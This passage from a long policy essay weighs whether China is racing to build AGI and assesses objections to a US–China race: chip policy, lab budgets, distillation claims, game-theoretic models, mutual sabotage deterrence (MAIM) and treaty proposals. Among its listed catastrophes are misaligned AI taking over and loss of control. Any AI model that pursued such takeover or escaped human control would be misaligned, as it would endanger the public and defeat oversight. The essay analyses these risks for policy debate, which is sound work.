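Official usage doesn't fully support her. In 2023 Beijing's city government published measures that used almost the same phrase, "exploring new paths toward" 通用人工智能, and named robots and brain-inspired systems as the paths. The city and two ministries also back the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which is tasked with building agents with core human cognitive abilities. In these cases the term means something close to AGI. But Inner Mongolia and Anhui have held "general AI" competitions for business applications, where "general-purpose" is the more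 natural reading. The translation alone therefore isn't enough to determine what the drafters of the Five-Year Plan meant.

### The case that Beijing is racing

These local examples come from *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), the most detailed argument that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI. Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, describes a strategy with two "inseparable" parts: putting AI into the economy to bring growth and political legitimacy, and making breakthroughs in the best models to free China from foreign technology. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products.

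Johnson is right that an emphasis on applications doesn't prove indifference to AGI, since a government can pursue both. But he reads AGI into texts that are about something else. He writes that the AI+ Initiative "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark", but the initiative's benchmarks are adoption rates for devices and agents. He also argues that a 2018 speech by Xi presupposed AGI ambitions, though he grants that Xi did not use the term.

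The economist Martin Chorzempa's contribution to the DigiChina forum is better evidence of how competitive the government feels. He counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan, along with military phrases such as "storm heavily fortified positions". He also saw striking similarities to the American AI Action Plan. However, Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) described the plan's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued". Even if Chorzempa is right, Beijing could be competing for industry and independence without racing to build AGI.

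### What the government has done

Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise compute, which it considers necessary for a serious state-led AGI effort. The Five-Year Plan does provide for a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explained in the DigiChina forum that it is meant to send work to underused data centres, so that China gets more out of its existing hardware. Such a network helps many ordinary users, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips with fast connections to one another. Paul Triolo noted in the same forum that the planners also want to explore building ultra-large clusters, which would suit training a leading model.

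China's limits on foreign chips are stronger evidence against a sprint. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Chinese officials limited imports to protect the domestic chip industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A government that expected AGI to decide everything within two or three years would be unlikely to limit imports of the best chips it could buy. The limits make more sense if Beijing wants to become self-sufficient over a longer period.

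In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Brookings researcher Kyle Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted to use AI as a general-purpose technology to strengthen industry and services. The "Manhattan Project-like program" he found in China was for making semiconductors. By his figures, domestic chips made up nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 percent or more before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026.

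Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has a similar view. He told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals "five years from now". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned in 2018 about the language of an AI race, wrote *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) with the researcher Kristy Loke. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising step towards it, but probably not enough. The two found no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project, and wrote that the race to AGI was between American companies.

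### What the laboratories want

Several Chinese companies say they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said he hopes to create it. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI "a certainty" and superintelligence "the ultimate goal", in Johnson's translation. The head of Zhipu, another leading developer, has stated the same ambition. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, convened a meeting of Chinese developers called AGI-Next, where he said his team had been asking since 2019 whether machines could "truly think, even just a little bit", as translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

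Chinese AI companies have much less money than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and in April 2026 Chan put the amount that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend that year at $650 billion. Alibaba's yearly figure is about a ninth of the average for those four. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Much of the big companies' spending pays for ordinary cloud services, so these figures don't measure spending on AGI.

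The laboratories' small budgets are better evidence of what they can afford than of what they want. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, the Beijing safety consultancy, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power makes no sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. Spreading AI through the economy suits China's strong industry, specialised data and mid-level talent. If scarcity is the main reason for the small budgets, Chinese laboratories might behave more like American ones once they had enough chips. American Affairs suggests instead that the Chinese state is sincerely betting on spreading AI.

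Some Chinese scientists also disagree with Silicon Valley about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI needs a body to act in the physical world. This makes some of the evidence for the diffusion reading ambiguous. Chan counts the more than 5,000 humanoid robots that the Chinese company Unitree made in 2025 as AI put to practical use, but Zhu could see them as a step towards AGI.

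### How far behind they are

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks said R1 showed that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. The most visible result in China was commercial, as companies added DeepSeek to products ranging from the messaging app WeChat to air conditioners. Three months later, Xi held the Politburo session.

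Analysts usually express the distance as a lag, the time between an American model reaching a certain level on a set of tests and a Chinese model matching it. Estimates since R1 differ considerably:

| Date | Source and method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei, comparing DeepSeek's model with older American ones | 7 to 10 months behind |
| December 2025 | Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, giving his own judgment | behind, "but not by years" |
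| March 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, counting the 28 top models | 7 are Chinese |
| April 2026 | Chan, from a range of industry tests | several months or more behind |
| 2026 | Asia Society, estimating the gap between the best models | 2 to 3 months behind, once 12 to 14 |

The Wang quotation comes from the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, the count of models from Caixin, and the shortest lag from Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Chan included long tasks that models carry out on their own, and judged that American models kept a clear lead overall. Chinese models lead in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, but that mostly shows how popular free models are, since developers can't download most of the best American ones.

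American laboratories are ahead even by the shortest of these lags. Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, had no doubt that American reasoning models were more sophisticated than DeepSeek's or Alibaba's. But he thought Chinese laboratories were probably well placed to follow closely if an American one reached superintelligence.

Test scores don't measure how many copies of a model each side can run. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, published just after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, raised the possibility that the ratio of computing power matters more than the gap in ability. If an American and a Chinese laboratory had AI models that were equally good at research, but the American one could run ten times as many copies, the models would score the same on every test and the American laboratory could still pull ahead by doing more research.

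### Did Chinese laboratories copy?

American companies say that Chinese developers made part of their progress by copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has reported large-scale distillation campaigns by three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar campaigns, which used networks of accounts to hide where the requests came from. The American laboratories now share information to stop such campaigns. Chan testified at a hearing entitled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

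Chan accepted that the campaigns were serious but argued that they do not fully explain China's progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far. He pointed to Chinese laboratories' published work on efficiency, which American researchers recognise as original. For example, DeepSeek developed a form of sparse attention, which reduces the computation and memory a model needs. Brookings reports that V3.2, a DeepSeek model that uses this method, nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning tasks.

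Neither side has shown how much of the Chinese models' performance comes from distillation. The accusers sell competing products, and Anthropic's chief executive campaigns for tighter chip controls, but only the accusers can see the suspicious accounts. If much of the performance does come from distillation, the measured lag makes China look closer to overtaking than it is, because a laboratory that learns from a stronger model needs that model to exist first. Such a laboratory could stay a few months behind for years without ever being able to take the lead.

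### Evidence that would decide it

So far, China's government appears to be competing hard in AI without racing to build AGI. A few Chinese companies appear to want AGI but have far less computing power than their American rivals. This could change, and some signs of a change would be visible.

The clearest sign that China was racing to build AGI would be the state giving one laboratory, or a merged group of laboratories, a very large share of the country's best chips. Johnson's reading makes this step likely in time, while Sheehan's and Chan's do not. A decision to buy as many foreign chips as Washington allows would also suggest that Beijing had begun to prioritize speed over self-sufficiency. Replacing targets for adoption with targets for what models can do would show that the government had committed money and officials to the half-sentence in the Five-Year Plan.

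Openness is a weaker sign of whether China is racing. A government hoping for a decisive strategic advantage would have good reason to stop its companies from giving their best models away, and in July 2026 Xi publicly committed China to open source. The ChinaTalk panel wondered whether the commitment would last, and discussed possible full nationalisation. But a company might close its models simply to earn more from them.

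Beijing could keep an AGI programme out of its published plans, but the programme would still need a large data centre, a great deal of electricity and tens of thousands of scarce chips. The Chinese companies that had to go without those chips would notice.

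## Objections to racing China and the replies

If China isn't racing to build AGI, the case for a Western lead is weaker, but its advocates can answer that China might start at any time. Many critics therefore argue that racing would be a mistake even against a determined rival. They dispute different premises, and some of their objections work better against people who want to prevail over China than against people who want a lead only to slow down safely, as Amodei proposed with his buffer of a few years.

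### Losing control

*The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark's reply to Amodei's entente essay, calls the contest a "suicide race" instead of an arms race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose as soon as either finishes, so it hardly matters which country is first.

This objection depends on a forecast that people will learn to build AGI before they learn to control it. Tegmark, whose group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, argues that companies spend much less on control than on capability. Most of what they call alignment trains a model not to say harmful things, which he compares to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory and other tools. In 2024, researchers had hardly begun to study how to control such hybrids.

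Tegmark challenged companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI, and argued that any company claiming to have a secret one was lying. He reasoned that a company that loses the race is better off if the winner can control its system, so it has no reason to hide a method that works. There is a precedent for such sharing. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a company might still have a reason for secrecy, because a method for controlling a powerful system might also help a rival build one.

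Most advocates of a lead accept that control could fail, but they think failure is less likely than Tegmark does, and they weigh it against the danger of a permanent dictatorship. One commenter on the essay considered this comparison the crux. He guessed that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acts to prevent it. Anyone who held those estimates and thought the two outcomes about equally bad would have a reason to race, while anyone who shared Tegmark's forecast would not.

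Tegmark disputes the premise that a leader with time to spare can use it to make AI safe. People who want a lead in order to slow down can agree with him about the state of the research and reply that the extra time is for improving it. They would then disagree about how much time is needed. Tegmark was willing to wait "another couple of decades" for AGI, while Amodei expects his buffer to last a few years, which would do little good if the problem takes twenty.

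In another post, Tegmark describes a camp in AI safety that wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own side should build it. Tegmark expects countries to restrict uncontrollable AI out of self-interest, but a government might not do so if it doubts the danger or doubts that its rival will show restraint.

### Why a shared disaster may not deter anybody

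The belief that somebody will build the system anyway can make the size of the disaster irrelevant. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows this with a model of two states that can each deploy AGI. Deploying costs I. With probability π the system is safe and gives the state that deployed it a prize V. With probability 1 − π it causes a disaster that costs each state D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

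- for the state that moves first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the state that waits, −(1 − π)D

The disaster term D is the same whether or not a state moves first, so it cancels when the state compares the two payoffs. The state does better by πV − I if it moves first, and should do so whenever V is larger than I/π, however terrible the disaster would be.

If I = 1, π = 0.8, V = 5 and D = 20, the state that moves first expects 4 − 4 − 1 = −1, and the state that waits expects −4. Moving first is better by 3, although both states would be better off if nobody deployed anything, because each would then get 0. If the disaster is ten times as bad (D = 200), the payoffs are −37 and −40, and moving first is still better by 3.

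Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which a state moves first even though it expects a loss. In the example, the region runs from 1.25, where moving first becomes better than waiting, to 6.25, where moving first breaks even. A worse disaster widens the region. Raising D from 20 to 200 leaves the lower end at 1.25 but moves the upper end to 51.25.

Tan points out that the destruction a war would cause does deter states in a nuclear standoff, because a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. But in his model, if a state waits, its rival is certain to deploy, and just as dangerously. Tan acknowledges this when he contrasts his work with the model of Abraham and colleagues, in which mutual caution is stable if an accident would do enough harm. Their countries are deciding whether to start a race, whereas he treats the rival's acceleration as given.

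A small extension shows how much depends on this. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if a state waits, and suppose that both get 0 if neither deploys. Moving first is then the better choice only if

πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D.

The size of the disaster, D, drops out of a state's decision only when q, the chance it gives that its rival will deploy, is 1. In the example, with D = 20, a state moves first if it puts q above 25 percent. With D = 200, it moves first only if it puts q above 92.5 percent. A larger disaster therefore restrains a state that thinks its rival might hold back, and the two are in a stag hunt again. This also weakens Tan's prediction that a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race because it changes only what states believe about D, since that belief affects a state's decision when q is below 1.

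The model also assumes that both states would deploy equally safe systems. If a state thinks its own system is safer, the advantage of moving first grows by D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 and D = 20, the advantage in the example rises from 3 to 5. Tan calls this increase the "saviour premium". Because of it, the people most afraid of a disaster may hurry the most, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. If the rival is more careful, or would deploy later after more testing, the premium becomes negative and fear of disaster becomes a reason to wait.

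Tan's results give some support to people who want a lead for the sake of safety. If a leader can verify that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, q is close to 0 and the leader can wait until its system is safe. Near the end of the race, however, a laggard that sees the leader about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan proposes promising the loser part of the prize, and in the example a share of about 44 percent would remove the suicide region. He also considers a penalty for unsafe deployment, but it would have to be twice each state's loss from the disaster, which he admits nobody could pay.

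### A race that brings on what it is meant to prevent

Katzke and Futerman dispute that a rival will race whatever happens. They argue that the two beliefs that motivate a race also make it extremely dangerous. These beliefs are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

The first danger is war. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders would see the project as a threat to their country's survival. They might try to stop it with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping that the war would stay limited. The United States couldn't escape by guarding its secrets well, because a rival that can steal the technology keeps pace, and one that cannot has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only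 three ways for Washington to race without a serious risk of war:

- China doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean, in which case there is no rival to race.
- The project stays secret, which is unlikely given its size.
- China thinks it can win. The race must then be close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Critics of racing China also cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, though the players risked nothing by attacking.

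The second danger is losing control of the AI, which would do the most harm if the AI could defeat every army. A decisive advantage also requires a very fast jump in capability, which leaves little time to develop ways to control the system.

The third danger remains even if people manage to control the system. The company, project leader or part of the security services running it would have the same decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup much easier. Democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people who had built the system quickly and in secret.

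They conclude that the contest is a stag hunt. In their illustrative table, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is more than about 11 percent. That threshold depends on mutual racing being nearly as bad as holding back alone. If holding back alone were worth −50, the state would need to be about 86 percent sure that the other would hold back. People who favor seeking a lead and fear Chinese domination above everything else would choose a number like that.

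Advocates can also reply that if China recognises the stakes only later, as Aschenbrenner expected, the United States can build its lead first. Beijing's present behaviour fits this reply, and so do some of Rendall and colleagues' doubts about preventive war. They think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, that cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and that a nuclear power would be unlikely to go to war over data centres that seem harmless. But they also warn that this could change if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A plan that depends on China not recognising the stakes is also hard to reconcile with essays that publicly call for an "eternal 1991".

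Katzke and Futerman largely accept the advocates' premises about decisive advantage but deny that those premises justify racing. Their argument about concentrated power goes further and attacks the advocates' moral premise. Someone who wants a lead only so that the leader can slow down can partly answer two of the three dangers, because a slower project leaves more time for control research and public oversight. The danger of war remains and could grow, because Beijing can't be sure why Washington wants a lead, and each month the leader pauses for safety gives its rival another month to attack.

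### Adding up the risks

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue from national self-interest, without relying on a moral duty to humanity. For much of the argument they grant the main premises of those who favor racing, including that other countries are racing or will. They still find that racing has greater downsides than its advocates admit.

They list five kinds of catastrophe, each able to kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

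- AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- People who control an obedient AI use it to dominate the world.
- A state attacks a rival to stop it from getting AGI.
- Rapid changes weaken one social system after another until they collapse together.
- People hand over decisions to AI bit by bit under competitive pressure, until they no longer govern anything.

These five risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If each had a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. Without any two of them, it would still be about 14 percent. Some can also recur long after the first AGI, so winning the race doesn't end them.

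Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also set out the best arguments for speed. Obedient AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so delay would postpone these benefits. If AI begins to improve itself, a decisive advantage could be close. Safety research may also depend on progress in AI, because researchers can't be sure that what they learn from weak systems applies to strong ones, and because strong systems might do some of the research. If so, slowing AI development would slow safety research too.

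Safety research depends on strong systems, and that dependence is a good reply to anyone who wants to pause now, but it doesn't show that a country should race. It supports pausing late in the process, when systems are strong enough to be worth studying, and a country can do that only if it still has time to spare. Aschenbrenner makes this argument for a lead.

Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes China would not attack while the United States was pulling ahead, and that Washington could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarm it at an acceptable cost. The plan also assumes that the American government would care about safety rules once it had won. They see little sign that the Trump administration does, and point out that in 2025 it dismissed many federal employees who worked on AI. That judgment may be too harsh, since the administration's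 action plan recommended research on controlling AI.

They see three risks in a race: losing it, starting a war and losing control of AI. They worry about a preventive attack, and also that a race would speed up the use of AI in weapons and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. A weaker nuclear state might even let software decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of that decision. Because AI capabilities are hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, two governments could also go to war, each believing it would win.

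How far these objections apply to a cautious leader depends partly on what racing means. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it as letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive a country's decisions about AI. A country that races in this sense refuses to slow itself down and tries to slow its competitors. Much of their criticism therefore doesn't apply to someone who supports chip controls on China but also wants strict safety rules at home. Rendall and colleagues' objection still does, because it concerns who will hold the lead and how they will use it. Amodei, for example, can propose a buffer but can't decide how a president will use it.

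### Talk that starts a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned in 2018 about the language of an AI race, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is dangerous because it misdescribes China and could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

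Transformer reports a single anecdote that shows how American talk of a race could affect a debate inside China without any order from Beijing. When the White House published its action plan in July 2025, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there remarked that the plan's opening claim, that the United States was in a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

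An example with invented numbers shows how racing can backfire. Suppose an all-out Chinese effort would reach AGI first 60 percent of the time if the United States holds back and 25 percent of the time if it races. Suppose also that the chance of such an effort is 20 percent if the United States holds back and 70 percent if it races. The overall chance that China comes first is then 12 percent if the United States holds back and 17.5 percent if it races. With these figures, racing makes a Chinese victory more likely whenever it raises the chance of an all-out Chinese effort above 48 percent.

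The objection is to the premise that China will race whatever the United States does. Advocates can reply, as Aschenbrenner does, that the industry's growth would alert China even without American speeches. Americans have also talked about an AI race with China since 2017. If such talk were strongly self-fulfilling, China would probably be racing by now, yet critics such as Ó hÉigeartaigh say it is not. Critics can answer that talk of a race to AGI in particular became common only in 2024, which may be too recent for it to have had its effect.

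People who want a lead in order to slow down have the same problem, since chip controls and public arguments for keeping China behind are visible whatever their motive. They could reduce it by dropping the language of dominance and by offering China a credible share of the benefits.

### Companies and the race story

Rendall and colleagues compare the American debate to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. Transformer has collected much of the record of such warnings about AI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release, ran a website warning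 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site.

OpenAI's 2025 comments on the government's planned AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal. The company cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright rules on training data. Also in 2025, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Defence contractors had a similar interest. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won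 a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war".

This record shows that the people who tell the story benefit from it, but it doesn't show that the story is false, because a company can profit from a true warning. The company's interest does make its word weaker evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China is close to overtaking the United States. Suppose also that a lobbyist would say China is close 95 percent of the time if it were true and 90 percent of the time if it were false. After hearing the lobbyist, that person should raise the estimate only to about 31 percent. Facts that don't depend on a lobbyist's word, such as how many foreign chips China chooses to import, are much more informative.

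Companies also use the idea of a race with China to support opposite policies, as Anthropic and Nvidia have done over chip exports. Each position suits the company that holds it, and the two companies can't both be right about what would help the United States.

The critics have connections too. Transformer's article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so the two are not independent sources. Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and RAND, two of the institutions the article credits with shaping the Biden administration's view of China. Transformer discloses this connection, which if anything gave it a reason to treat them more gently.

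Evidence of lobbying is most relevant to the premise that a leader will use its lead to work on safety, and it doesn't refute any premise about China or superintelligence. It should therefore trouble people who want a lead for the sake of safety more than people who want to win. SB 1047 would have made companies use some of their time for safety tests, and its opponents argued against it by citing the need to stay ahead of China.

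## Deterrence and treaties as alternatives to winning

Critics of a race with China still need to say what a government should do if it thinks its rival may build superintelligence first. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, proposed an answer in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Two months earlier, Wang had bought the advertisement telling President Trump that America must win. *Superintelligence Strategy* still describes a race between nations, but it advises both sides against a sprint.

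### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that a state with sole access to superintelligence could dominate every rival, including nuclear powers. They argue that a government that believes this can't rely on a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully, so rival governments will threaten to sabotage each other's projects before they succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect it to arise by default and want governments to make it more stable.

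The threats would escalate in steps. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ranks them from cyberattacks on training runs, through covert sabotage of data centres, to open missile strikes and worse, with each step much less likely than the one before. Starting with the mildest steps leaves time to negotiate.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that sabotage is feasible. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Defending all of this would take time and money that a racer would rather spend on AI.

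The example from Tan's model in the previous section gives a rough idea of how well sabotage would have to work. When a disaster means a loss of 20 for each state, a state rushes if it thinks its rival is more than 25 percent likely to deploy. If the rival is certain to try, the state waits only if it expects sabotage to succeed at least 75 percent of the time. When the loss is 200, a success rate of 7.5 percent is enough. These figures leave out the expense and risks of the sabotage itself, including the risk of war.

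The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still strike back. Tan argues that an AGI race has no second strike, because the loser would be too weak to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, since a state would act before its rival finished. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM would work without proof of who carried out the sabotage, because a developer that expects to lose its project has a reason to hesitate.

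### Would the threat work?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and find each missing or doubtful in AI.

One is a clear red line. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a leader could advance without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", when a large fleet of AIs designs its successors without people. They add that vague threats can also deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that limit.

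That example also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same kind of threat, from the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review, as a reason China might not dare to attack an American AI project. If vague nuclear threats deter cyberattacks, they deter the early steps that MAIM relies on.

A rival also has to see the danger in time. Developers might spread training over many sites or put their data centres underground, and outsiders could misjudge a system they can see. David Abecassis, who works on AI governance at MIRI, warned that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years in most projections. Nobody has observed a recursion, so both figures are forecasts. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that this kind of deterrence assumes rivals can detect some level of progress and interrupt it early enough to prevent AI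 smarter than people.

Sabotage might not stop a determined developer, who could rebuild data centres or move the work. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, also noted that a state loses its project whether it stops work or is sabotaged, which weakens the threat. Suppose a project survives sabotage with probability p and is then worth V, and suppose that if it does not survive, the state suffers a loss K beyond the project itself. Carrying on is better than stopping when pV is greater than (1 − p)K. If K is zero, any chance of success makes it better to carry on. If V is 10 and p is 10 percent, K must be above about 1.1 to deter the state.

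In effect, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that K is large. A defiant state would have to pay to protect its project, and its refusal to negotiate would justify harsher measures. They also say MAIM could be useful without preventing superintelligence, by pushing a rival towards less dangerous methods and allowing some years to build a better system of inspection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise expect deterrence to slow AI without halting it permanently, because better algorithms and hardware will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. They add that if projects became resistant to cyberattack, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be very unstable.

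Delaney later estimated a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show that someone can find every step more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

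### The price of staying vulnerable

MAIM conflicts with plans for a Western lead. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want to lock down American laboratories, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening a project against sabotage could look like a drastic escalation. According to Delaney, supporters of MAIM might build data centres far from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people, and stop short of the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening. Those who want America to race would instead protect the sites and promise severe retaliation.

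In a collection from Perry World House and RAND, Karl Mueller explains that a government can discourage attack by defending its AI projects, threatening to retaliate or reassuring its rival. It can't do all of these fully at once, since the vulnerability that reassures a rival also invites an attack. Leaving American projects open to sabotage would also be politically difficult, because private companies own them. Mueller thinks China might not want to attack anyway, and might instead let the Americans get to AGI first, steal what it could and try to use the technology better.

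Some RAND researchers want stability without threats of sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that it avoids disaster however the technology develops. They would not try to win the race or slow it. Both approaches require less of a rival than MAIM does, but they offer little protection if the main danger is losing control of an American system.

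### A ban with inspectors

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. In the Institute's polling, 64 percent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a ban would give China an enormous advantage, and pointed to Alibaba's $53 billion investment plan.

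The statement set a goal but included no plan for how governments would enforce it. MIRI's governance team addressed enforcement in November 2025 with a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Owners of more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 would have to keep them at declared sites, where inspectors could check how they were used. The draft would also restrict research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect, since better algorithms need fewer calculations to reach the same capability.

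The ceiling is about one-twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. If chips run at 30 percent of their top speed, as Sastry and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would take nearly seven years to reach it, while 10,000 would take about four days. CNAS's estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone starts at 10,000. Enforcing a treaty of this kind would therefore require finding chips that have already gone missing, as well as tracking new ones.

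Enforcement makes the treaty more like MAIM than it first appears. In a 2023 *Time* article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote that members of such a treaty should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence could lead to a treaty, because rivals won't accept a voluntary halt unless somebody can detect and stop violations.

### Pausing out of self-interest

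Roussel and colleagues argue that a state might choose a moratorium for its own sake, even if it doesn't trust its rival. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the October statement, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

Their two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a disaster −C, where W is the winner's advantage. The 15 percent risk of disaster from the first section again applies only if the winner raced. Two equal states win half the time each if they make the same choice. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins with probability

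1 / (1 + exp(−B)), where B = 0.15/σ

and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. The higher σ is, the less haste helps. The three ranges in the first section used σ = 0.1. If σ is 0.2 and W is 1, so that a safe loser gets nothing, the racer's chance of winning is 68 percent. The payoffs for one of two equal states are then:

| Cost of disaster (C) | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
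|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

When C is 0.5, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 1.5, each state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 30 percent likely to pause. When C is 3, pausing is better even against a rival that races, so neither state has to trust the other.

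For equal states, the conditions are:

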